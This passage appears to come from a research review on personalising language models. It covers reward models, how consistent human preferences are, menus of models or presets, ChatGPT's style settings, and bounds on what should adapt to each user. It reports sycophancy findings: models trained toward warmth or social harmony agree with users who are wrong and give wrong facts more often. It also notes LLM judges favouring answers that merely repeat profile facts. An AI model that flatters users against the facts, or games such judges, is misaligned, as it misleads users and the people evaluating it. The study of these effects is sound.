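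Dong and colleagues explain this by the room for personalisation, the gap between a pooled reward model's accuracy and individual users' consistency. A pooled model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 81% to 87% of the time for each of the five annotators. The researchers doubt that human consistency exceeds 90%. If that is the ceiling on accuracy, personalisation could add three to nine percentage points. On the synthetic datasets, training reward models on individual users' preferences lowered the models' scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%.

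A smaller experiment on Reddit summaries found a slight benefit. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each. These models were right on 53.2% and 52.7% of test pairs, compared with 52.1% for a single model. The paper gives no error bars for these differences, and all three models are barely better than guessing.

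*Personalized RewardBench* seems to leave models more room to improve. It contains 2,830 questions from different people, each with a rubric listing what that person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that avoided it. None of the reward models tested, including current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, chose the right answer more than 76% of the time in any subject area. Gemini-3-Flash scored 98% to 99% when given the rubric.

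In the main test, the models received only the question and the two answers, so that gap doesn't measure how badly they use information about a person. Their better-than-chance results probably reflect general answer quality to some extent, since human raters scored the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than the chosen ones on a five-point scale for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Adding a person's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned those questions into a predicted rubric, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. People's histories therefore contain some usable information about what they want covered, but the benchmark has only one test question per person, so it can't show whether a preference carries over from one question to the next.

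### When people judge personalised answers

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested each step of a common approach to personalization. In this approach, a system extracts facts about a user from past conversations, picks the relevant ones and uses them in a new answer. They used 550 real conversations from 50 people and hired three annotators to judge the results.

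Extraction was less reliable on real conversations than on synthetic ones. Over half of the doubtful or rejected facts were overgeneralisations, such as inferring from a single translation request that the user was learning French. Language models also picked 40% to 60% of the extracted facts as relevant to a given prompt, while each annotator thought that only about 20% should affect the answer.

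In the last step, the researchers gave five models only the facts that most of the annotators had judged relevant. Even so, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than a generic answer to the same prompt. The average rating was 3.18 on a scale where 3 meant no preference, so personalisation helped slightly overall. Language models used as judges gave higher ratings, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02.

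Zhang, Liu and August then trained reward models to predict the annotators' ratings. The predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some of the difficulty comes from disagreement among the annotators, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.325 with each other. But averaging three people's ratings removes part of the noise. If their disagreements were independent errors, a perfect predictor of their shared judgement would reach a correlation of nearly 0.8. The reward models fell well short, perhaps because there were only 367 rated combinations of an answer and a fact.

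The annotators were also judging answers meant for people they didn't know, so they could notice a clumsy or irrelevant use of personal facts but couldn't tell whether the original user would have liked the answer. The study is good evidence that personalised answers often fail to impress a reader, but weaker evidence about whether a system can learn one person's preferences.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) comes closer to that question. It tested tools that write research reports and had the users themselves judge the personalised reports. Four language models, given six examples and the same material as the user, tried to predict whether the user would be satisfied. They did no better than a rule that always guesses the more common response. The result applies to ready-made judges, and a model trained on users' own ratings might do better. The clearest sign that real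 people like answers adapted to them is still Shenfeld and colleagues' small test with volunteers.

### Why simulated users make personalisation look easier

Real people are less consistent than simulated users, which usually apply a fixed list of tastes every time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two answers they would rather receive, and ten of them repeated some comparisons after three days. These ten preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 repeated comparisons, and in 58.6% of those where their original preference was only slight.

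People's inconsistency limits how well any system can predict their choices. If a person picks the first answer with probability $p$ in each session, independently, their choices in two sessions agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. An agreement rate of 68% means that even a perfect model of these people would predict at most 80% of their choices. For slight preferences, the limit is 71%. The true limits are uncertain, because the sample was small and participants could also answer that the two were about the same. The limit is 100% for a simulated user who always makes the same choice.

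PRISM's participants were inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each participant gave to very similar items, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. Such gaps were common, though some may reflect real differences between the items.

Simulations can also favour a method by sharing its assumptions, as LoRe's simulated users did. Researchers often make simulated users disagree far more than people do, as in P-SOUPS. A simulated user comes with an accurate profile, whereas a system serving real people has to infer one from a few conversations and may get it wrong.

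Using language models as judges adds another bias. Zhang, Liu and August found that several models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a personal fact, for instance by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning". Human annotators showed almost no preference for such mentions. The models that mentioned personal facts most often in their own answers also tended to favour such mentions most when judging. If such a model writes the answers, simulates the user and scores the result, a system can appear to personalise well by doing little more than repeating facts from the user's profile.

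### Separating taste, context and noise

Repeating comparisons with the same people would show how much of their disagreement is a matter of taste. Let $p_u$ be the probability that user $u$ picks the short sleep advice over the detailed plan. If everyone makes the choice twice, independently, then

$$\text{agreement}_{\text{same person}}-\text{agreement}_{\text{different people}}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_u),$$

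where the first term is how often a person repeats their own choice and the second is how often two people make the same choice. Repetition can therefore tell indifference from division, which pooled data can't. Suppose 60% of all choices go to the short answer. If everyone is equally undecided, people agree with themselves 52% of the time, no more often than they agree with each other. If everyone has a fixed favourite, two different people still agree 52% of the time, but people always agree with themselves.

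A full study would vary one thing at a time.

| Second comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Same person, pair and situation, some weeks later | Noise, plus any real change in taste |
| Same person and pair, different situation | The effect of context, after allowing for noise |
| Same person, new prompt, same difference in style | Whether the taste carries over to other prompts |
| Different person, same pair and situation | Differences between people, after allowing for noise |

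For the second row, participants could choose between a short and a long answer about sleep, once as someone lying awake at midnight and once as someone planning a new routine. If everyone switches from the short answer to the long one, a shared reward that takes the situation into account is enough. The system needs personal weights for each context only if people switch in different ways.

Researchers should reverse the order of the answers in the second session, so that a habit of picking the one on the left isn't mistaken for a stable preference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this procedure for ratings of how similar two answers were, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Preferences appear to be less stable, so measuring them requires many more repeats than the 75 collected so far. If 500 people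 each repeated 20 comparisons, the standard error of the agreement rate would be about half a percentage point, or somewhat more because each person's choices are related.

The same participants could then test a personalised system that had learned from their first session. In a second session, each person would choose between an answer adapted to them, an answer adapted to another participant and the best shared answer, without knowing which was which. If the system had learned individual tastes, people would choose the answer adapted to them most often, whereas if it had only made improvements that most people like, they would choose the two adapted answers equally often.

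## How many models or presets a varied population needs

If a system can't reliably predict each person's taste, a developer can offer a few versions and let people choose. A menu is a small fixed set of models, policies or presets, from which each user gets the one that suits them best. It needs no record of anyone's past choices, because users can try the options and keep the one they like. The value of a menu $S$ is

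$$V(S)=\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{s\in S} r_u(s)\Big],$$

where $r_u(s)$ is the utility that user $u$ gets from option $s$, averaged over the prompts they bring. A menu with one option is a shared policy, and a menu with every possible option would give all users their favourite.

| Menu in the running example | Type 1 users (60%) | Type 2 users (40%) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
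| B and C | 0.7 | 1 | 0.82 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The menu {A, B} achieves 1.0, as much as a separate model for every user would. C is the best single answer, but it adds nothing once A and B are available.

### Why each addition helps less

Adding an option helps only the users who like it better than everything already on the menu. For user $u$, the gain from adding $t$ to $S$ is

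$$\max\Big(0,\; r_u(t)-\max_{s\in S} r_u(s)\Big).$$

Adding options to a menu never makes a user's best option worse, so a new option improves the larger menu by no more than it would have improved the smaller one. This property, called submodularity, still holds after averaging over users. In the example, C is worth 0.7 alone, adds 0.28 to a menu containing only A, and adds nothing to {A, B}.

How much each option adds depends on the order in which options are added. A developer who starts with B gets a value of 0.4 and then gains 0.6 by adding A, so the second step helps more than the first. Greedy selection always adds the option with the largest gain, so its gains never increase from one step to the next. In the example, it picks C for 0.7, then A for 0.18, then B for 0.12. It never removes C, the compromise it started with, so after two steps it has 0.88, although {A, B} would have been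 worth 1.0.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if no utility is negative, a greedy menu of $k$ options is worth at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the best menu of that size. Let $V^{*}$ be the value of the best menu, and let the gap be the difference between $V^{*}$ and the current menu's value. Adding all $k$ of the best menu's options to the current menu would bring its value to at least $V^{*}$. By submodularity, the gains from adding each option separately sum to at least the gap, so at least one option closes $1/k$ of it or more, and the greedy choice does no worse. After $k$ steps the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k V^{*}$, which is less than $V^{*}/e$. For two options the guarantee is 75%, and greedy selection got 88% in the example.

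These percentages depend on where the reward scale's zero is, which is arbitrary when rewards are learned from comparisons. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) prove that greedy additions to an existing menu achieve at least 63% of the best possible improvement over that menu, wherever zero is.

### Covering every mix of goals

Greedy selection requires knowing how good each option is, which is expensive if each option is a model that the developer has yet to train. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, propose an algorithm called PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs) that decides which models to train. It represents a preference as a list of weights $w$ on $d$ reward functions, such as brevity and helpfulness. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and a policy's score is

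$$J_w(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i R_i(\pi)-f(\pi),$$

where $R_i(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward of kind $i$ and $f(\pi)$ is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. PALM looks for a small set of policies such that, for every possible $w$, at least one policy scores at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}(w)-\delta$. Here $\mathrm{opt}(w)$ is the best achievable score, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the shortfalls the developer will accept.

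PALM first lays a grid over the possible weights, spacing the points by ratios because even spacing can distort small weights. With even steps of 0.1, for example, weights of 0.95 and 0.05 could be rounded to 0.9 and 0.1, which doubles the second weight. A cut-off near zero keeps the number of points finite.

PALM then runs a "lazy" search, which trains a new policy only where the existing ones might not be good enough. Suppose the best scores at two grid points are 1.0 and 0.8. Every policy's score is linear in the weights, so the best score halfway between the points can't exceed 0.9. If an existing policy already scores 0.88 there, a new one could improve on it by at most 0.02, so training one is unnecessary. Finally, PALM removes the policies that the others make redundant.

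Kim and colleagues prove that the number of policies is at most

$$d\left(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1},$$

where smaller values of $\mu$ and $\alpha$ mean tighter tolerances. This is a worst case and a very loose one. With $\mu=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, it allows about 557 policies for two rewards and 232,000 for three. In the experiments, far fewer were enough to cover the weights closely.

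| Task | Rewards | Points in the grid | Policies optimised | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | Brevity, helpfulness | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | Answer quality, safety | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| General assistance | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | Four of 19 qualities | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

The last column gives the largest portfolio that Kim and colleagues report for each task, so it isn't an estimate of how many policies a population needs. They compared PALM with equally large portfolios built from evenly spaced or random weights. PALM's worst shortfall was smaller, with a few exceptions among small portfolios. PALM had the advantage of optimising more policies than it kept, whereas the other methods kept every policy they optimised. But a version of PALM with an evenly spaced grid, which optimised about as many policies, also generally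 did worse than PALM.

Evenly spaced weights can add a policy that behaves much like one already in the portfolio. In the safety task, both PALM and even spacing included a policy for each reward alone. Even spacing added one with equal weights, and its answer to a question about killing rabbits for fun was nearly identical to the safety-only policy's. PALM added one with weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which gave a clearly different answer.

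No people took part in these experiments, and PALM gives every mix of goals the same importance whether or not anyone holds it. If the utilities of type 1 and type 2 users are treated as two rewards, someone who weighted them equally would get 0.5 from either A or B and 0.7 from C, so PALM would keep C unless it was set to tolerate that loss. But the population in the running example includes no such person, and {A, B} serves it perfectly. PALM therefore suits a developer who doesn't know which preferences are common, while one who has data on real users may need fewer options.

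### Small portfolios on Arena votes

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) looked for small portfolios in 89,193 votes from the Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena). The votes compared 52 models on prompts in 116 languages. The researchers grouped the votes by language, language family, type of task, and combinations of these, such as Dutch prompts about creativity. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to every group with at least 50 votes, which gave 389 rankings including the global one.

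Moondra and colleagues count a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the portfolio gave the actual winner a high enough probability. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. The researchers conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five preference clusters.

The 96% doesn't support that conclusion, because this kind of coverage is easy to achieve. A ranking that makes confident predictions and its exact reverse would together cover every vote. Five confident rankings in random orders would cover about $1-(1/2)^5$, or 97%. The rankings are also fitted to the votes they are meant to explain, and with only 50 votes on 52 models, a ranking can fit nearly any set of votes. The models' scores were less spread out in rankings fitted to random groups than in rankings by language, which is some evidence that language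 matters, provided the random groups were equally small.

In the same paper, the researchers also selected portfolios of models, which are closer to what a developer would offer. Each vote compares only two models, so they used the rankings that best predicted the vote to estimate which other models the voter would like. A model covers a vote if they estimated at least an 80% chance that the voter would consider it as good as the winner.

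| How the models were chosen | Votes covered by the first model | By six models | By ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the global ranking | 11% | 21% | 35% |
| Integer programme | 16% | 39% | 52% |
| Greedy selection | 30% | 61% | 74% |

Six models chosen for variety therefore seem to cover two to three times as many votes as the global top six. But Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first on both the global list and the integer programme's list, and it covers 11% of votes on one and 16% on the other. The lists apparently use different estimates of voters' preferences, so part of the gap in coverage between the two sets of six may come from how those preferences were estimated.

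Arena doesn't identify voters either, as Moondra and colleagues acknowledge, so disagreement between votes could come from taste or noise. A better test would choose a portfolio using some of each person's votes, then count how often that person's best option in the portfolio won their later votes.

### Rewards that match how people split

Another way to build a menu is to learn several rewards that together reproduce the population's disagreements. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call a set of rewards pairwise calibrated if the share of rewards favouring an answer matches the share of people who do. With $k$ rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$ whose weights $q_j$ sum to 1, the condition is

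$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y)>r_j(x,y')\big]\;=\;p(y,y')$$

for every pair of answers, where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if reward $j$ ranks $y$ higher and 0 otherwise. If 60% of people prefer the short sleep advice, rewards with a total weight of 60% should prefer it too.

The method needs no user identities or predefined groups, but developers need several people to judge each pair to estimate $p$. An approximate match takes few rewards. If developers draw $k$ people at random and weight their rewards equally, the expected squared error on any pair is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five rewards keep the typical error to ten percentage points, however large the population is. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that about $1/\varepsilon$ rewards are enough for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$. They also show that developers can drop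 the rewards that differ most from the population's preferences with a limited loss of calibration.

Nobody can observe people's rewards directly, so the researchers train the set one reward at a time. They fit the first reward to the observed vote shares. They fit each later one to the remaining errors and then readjust all the weights. On four datasets, sets of two to four rewards matched held-out vote shares better than the best possible single reward, and the gains tapered off around six rewards.

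The single reward in that comparison is easier to beat than it sounds, because the researchers require it to give all its support to one answer. When preferences between two answers split 60–40, its squared error is at least 0.16. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward can predict the 60% and have no error.

A calibrated set may also offer the wrong options. In the running example, a set is perfectly calibrated if it gives 60% of the weight to a reward that ranks the answers A, C, B and 40% to one that ranks them B, C, A. The same set would also be perfectly calibrated for the other population that produces the same comparisons, in which 27% of people like C best. A menu built from those two rewards would not offer these people their favourite. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept that comparisons of two answers can't distinguish the two populations, and suggest asking people to pick the best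 of three or more answers.

### Do existing models cover what people value?

Users can already choose between models from competing companies. Mitic and colleagues tested how well these models cover people's values, using ten scenarios in which two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) conflict. In one scenario, a user with few savings has had a bad day at work and wants help with a resignation letter. The assistant can either talk through the decision first, which the researchers label helpfulness, or just write the letter, which they label autonomy.

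The researchers analysed the choices of 1,649 US adults, who saw each scenario twice, the second time with the options reversed. A person's profile is the share of their consistent choices that favoured each value. The researchers also gave the test to 27 language models, using 21 wordings of every scenario, and kept the default profiles of the 23 that answered consistently enough. Safety was the top value for 33% of people, honesty for 23%, autonomy for 19%, helpfulness for 18% and equity for 8%. No model put autonomy or helpfulness first, although 37% of the participants did.

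Mitic and colleagues score how well a model fits a user by multiplying the user's weight on each value by the model's weight on it and adding up the products. Regret is the gap between the scores of the best available model and the best possible one. It averaged 0.140 for the 23 existing defaults, but only 0.074 for two hypothetical models, one devoted entirely to honesty and the other entirely to autonomy.

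This measure strongly favours extreme models. Each value appears in four of the ten scenarios, so someone who ranks the five values consistently has weights of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%. A model that made every choice as this person would has the same weights and scores $0.16+0.09+0.04+0.01=0.30$. A model with all its weight on the person's top value scores 0.40. A perfect copy of the user therefore has a regret of 0.10, which is worse than the average for the two hypothetical models. A real model could not easily match those two in the audit, because one that chose honesty at every opportunity would register a weight of only 40% if all its choices were consistent.

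Mitic and colleagues acknowledge that a single-value ideal looks odd for people with balanced values, and repeated the analysis using the distance between a user's profile and the nearest model's profile.

| Menu | Average regret, original measure | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 23 existing defaults | 0.140 | 0.226 |
| Honesty-only and autonomy-only models | 0.074 | 0.817 |
| Two mixed profiles, chosen to fit the participants | – | 0.235 |
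| Three mixed profiles, chosen to fit the participants | – | 0.217 |

The two single-value models now do 3.6 times worse than the existing menu. A few well-placed options can still do about as well as 23 similar ones, and the main gap is still autonomy. One of the two best mixed profiles gives autonomy a weight of 31%, about twice as much as any existing default does.

The trilemma in the paper's title concerns three aims a developer may have: keeping the menu within budget, giving each user nearly the best option on it, and keeping average regret similar across groups with different top values. No way of assigning users to options can meet all three if even the most equal menu within budget leaves a large gap between groups. For example, by the original measure, three models devoted to safety, honesty and autonomy reduce average regret to 0.032, but regret among people who put equity first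 rises to 0.215, from 0.175 with the existing models. A different set of three keeps every group's regret to 0.093 or less, but average regret is then 0.045.

The sizes of these trade-offs depend on the measure, the hypothetical models and the forced choices. Each conflict between two values is represented by only one scenario, and some people would consider writing the resignation letter the helpful choice. The audit also covers only default behaviour, not what users can get by giving a model instructions.

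### ChatGPT's style settings

As of September 2026, OpenAI lists six preset response styles for ChatGPT besides the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. A preset changes how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. In OpenAI's sample replies to the question "Do ants farm fungi?", the Efficient reply is four short sentences, while the Professional reply explains the ants' method step by step.

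Users can also ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI introduced these controls in December 2025, about a month after the Professional, Candid and Quirky presets. Seven base styles and three levels for each characteristic give 567 combinations. None of the four characteristics controls length, and OpenAI specifies that a less warm or less enthusiastic answer should be as long and complete as before. A user who wants brief sleep advice can choose Efficient, but one who wants a detailed plan has to write an instruction because no preset matches.

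The chosen preset applies to every chat, so it can't by itself make answers brief for work and detailed for study. OpenAI reduces this problem by letting users adjust the style with instructions in a conversation. Presets generally don't affect requested outputs in ChatGPT, such as code or an email draft.

Nobody seems to have published the value of this menu, or of any menu of response styles, for real users. OpenAI could estimate it by having a sample of people rate all seven styles on their own prompts without knowing which was which. Seven styles make only 127 possible menus, so a computer could check them all to find how much of the value the best two or three styles would keep. People would have to rate several answers in each style, because liking a single answer could be mistaken for preferring its style.

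An extra option can also harm people who never choose it, and the formula for $V(S)$ does not count this harm. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that training for ChatGPT's former Nerdy preset accidentally rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The preset produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, so a third of the mentions came from other styles. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. OpenAI withdrew the preset in March 2026.

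### Most users may never leave the default

$V(S)$ assumes that all users end up with their best option, but people can't benefit from a setting they never open. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many users change their preset. The only public clue is the 2.5% figure for Nerdy, which measures its share of responses, not of users. If each of the six current alternatives had that same share, 85% of responses would still be in the default style.

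Suppose a fraction $c$ of the people who would gain from switching do switch. In the running example, the menu {A, B} with A as the default is then worth $0.6+0.4c$, and offering all three answers with C as the default is worth $0.7+0.3c$.

| Share who switch when it would help them | C only | A and B, default A | A, B and C, default C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
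| 25% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If fewer than a quarter of them switch, {A, B} is worse than giving everyone the compromise. C adds nothing when everyone chooses perfectly, but it is the best default whenever some people don't. A developer should therefore choose the default as carefully as if it were the only option, then add alternatives for the people it serves worst.

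People who don't switch may also differ from those who do. Mitic and colleagues audited defaults partly because users have to know what to ask for before they can steer a model, and they suggest that people with more technical knowledge are better at this. If so, a menu hidden in the settings would mostly help confident users.

A system could instead assign people to options, but it might assign some of them wrongly. When Mitic and colleagues assigned participants using only half of their answers, the two-model menu's advantage over existing models fell from 47% to 42% by the original measure. When they used only each person's top value, the advantage was still 35%. One question may therefore be enough to assign people to options in a small menu if the options are clearly different.

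## What should adapt to the user and what should stay the same

The methods described so far can adapt almost any feature of an answer, including features that should be the same for everyone. They also treat the answer a user prefers as the best one for that user. This is reasonable when a user prefers shorter sleep advice, but not when a user would prefer to hear that a dangerous symptom is harmless.

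### The case for adaptation

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training serves an average user who doesn't exist. If half the public wants terse answers and half wants long ones, a medium answer may satisfy nobody fully. People with unusual tastes do worst, and each additional unusual taste adds to their disadvantage. If users split 60–40 on each of formality, detail and directness, and the three tastes are independent, only 22% of users are in the majority on all three, and 6% are always in the minority.

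Gârbacea's other arguments concern fairness and autonomy. A few thousand annotators, most of them English-speaking, Western and educated, supply the judgements that shape answers for users all over the world. She argues that users are entitled to decide how a model talks to them, and that a single default imposes other people's choices on them. She expects critics to reply that most users already seem satisfied. She answers that satisfied users have never seen what a better-fitting model would give them, and that a high overall satisfaction rate can hide a badly served minority.

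The idea of an average user is slightly misleading, because pooled training can produce what the majority prefers, as in the running example, rather than a midpoint that suits nobody. The arguments about minorities and autonomy are just as strong without that idea.

### Whether anybody loses

Gârbacea also claims that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. In the running example, this is true if the system always knows who is asking. The next table shows what happens to each type of user when the system identifies them correctly only 65% of the time.

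| Policy | Type 1 users (60%) | Type 2 users (40%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C for everyone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Guess the type, then give A or B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Guess the type, then give A or C | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Always know the type | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

At this accuracy, the best policy gives each user either A or C. Compared with giving everyone the compromise, it helps the majority but lowers the minority's utility from 0.70 to 0.46, because the system mistakes 35% of type 2 users for type 1 and gives them an answer they value at zero. Compared with giving everyone A, it helps the minority but lowers the majority's utility. Neither change is a Pareto improvement. Systems have also predicted real people's tastes poorly so far.

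Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. An average gain can't establish that nobody lost.

Her claim is much more likely to hold when users choose for themselves. If everyone keeps the old default but can switch, people will mostly switch only when they prefer the alternative. But Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, point out that minority communities may need to change more of a model's defaults, which would mean more work for them.

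The calculation also leaves out everyone except the user. A person who asks for arguments against vaccinating a child, with no mention of the evidence in favour, may be delighted with the result, but the child is worse off.

### The case for common behaviour

People who disagree about a policy can still argue usefully if they start from roughly the same facts. They would lose this common ground if each person's assistant selected and interpreted the facts to suit their existing opinions. Recommendation systems on social media already choose what people see, but a language model also summarises and explains it, so Gârbacea thinks the effect could be stronger. She also notes an opposite danger in a uniform model, citing a study in which people who used language models extensively wrote nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

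Developers are also easier to hold to account when a model behaves the same way for everyone. An auditor can then test a single default to learn what every user receives, whereas a harmful answer that depends on one person's private profile may never appear in a test. Auditors can still examine a personalised model by asking the same question with many different profiles and checking for changes that shouldn't occur, which is how researchers test for the effects of memory.

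A system that knows which arguments and emotional appeals work on a person could manipulate them into buying a product or supporting a candidate, or could slowly change what they want. Gârbacea accepts this, but replies that forcing everyone to use a model built for the majority is manipulation too. This reply is weak because a common default, though it certainly influences people, doesn't exploit knowledge of one person's fears, and anybody can inspect it.

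The last argument is that people's choices in the moment can differ from what serves them. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that personalised alignment gives people what they would endorse on reflection, especially when a system infers preferences from behaviour. Someone may enjoy a model's praise for their business plan today but wish next year that it had mentioned the plan's flaws.

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's choices reward it by grading answers from three preference datasets on how far they agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, with ties in the rest. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of the gap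 came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But on moral and interpersonal claims that the graders judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's annotators chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and conclude that it doesn't support the simple story that annotators teach models to flatter. However, training can amplify a weak preference. When one Chatbot Arena answer was more agreeable than the other, voters chose it 59% of the time, close to the 60–40 split that became 98–2 in the earlier calculation with $\beta=0.1$. Real rewards reflect many other qualities, and the researchers did not train models on these datasets, so nobody knows how much amplification occurs in practice.

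They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against automated judges. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for each. Some instructions equated the value with agreement. Under those for social harmony, models scored higher for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them. For 20 randomly chosen values, the difference went in both directions. A developer can therefore encourage sycophancy by defining a good quality carelessly, though the effect here was small.

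### Personalisation within bounds

Most writers on this topic want some features of a model to adapt and others to stay fixed. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose three tiers of rules. National or international law sets limits that nobody can change. Within those limits, the company providing the model can add its own restrictions and requirements, and users decide the rest. For example, the law might forbid help with fraud, a company might exclude sexual content, and a user might ask for short answers. In the 2024 version of their argument, they keep the idea of a hierarchy and say it should depend on risk.

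The tiers specify who decides but give no guidance on what they should decide, so a government could use the first tier to make every model repeat its propaganda. Gârbacea's later framework covers the content of these decisions and divides behaviour into three categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Appropriate to personalise | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users, emotional conversations |
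| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, refusal to harm others |

For the middle category, she requires that users can see, correct and delete what the system has inferred about them. She separates the first category from the last by asking whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects other people. This test doesn't quite match her table, because she puts factual accuracy in the last category even though a user's false belief about their own headache may harm only them. A better reason for keeping it there is that people can't make a real choice about a risk if the model has misdescribed it. Respect for users' autonomy is therefore a reason to give everyone the same facts, as well as a reason to adapt style to each person.

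In the notation used earlier, let $F(x)$ be the set of answers to prompt $x$ that meet the common standards, such as being accurate and including any necessary warning. Bounded personalisation then returns

$$\arg\max_{y\in F(x)} r_u(x,y).$$

The set $F(x)$ doesn't depend on the user's tastes. If the system knows the users' preferences, choosing an answer from this set for each user is still at least as good as choosing a single answer from it for everyone, by the same proof as before.

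Treating accuracy as one more feature with a personal weight would not give the same protection. Suppose an accurate answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for agreement, and a flattering one scores 0 and 1. A user whose weights are 1 on accuracy and 1.5 on agreement would get the flattering answer. In the bounded version, it is hard to decide whether an answer belongs in $F(x)$. That version also assumes that an answer's style can change without affecting its accuracy.

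### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this assumption on five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a set of real conversations to be warmer, trained each model on the results, and compared it with its original version on questions with definite answers. Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that the training set had 3,667 replies and that they instructed GPT-4o to preserve every fact.

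| Questions | Average increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General trivia | 4.9 points |

Warm models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four tests. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, so warm models were least reliable for the users who may want warmth the most.

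Several checks make it unlikely that the training had simply damaged the models. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length barely changed the result. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. Using the system prompt to ask a model to be warm, instead of training it, had a smaller and less consistent effect, though errors still rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

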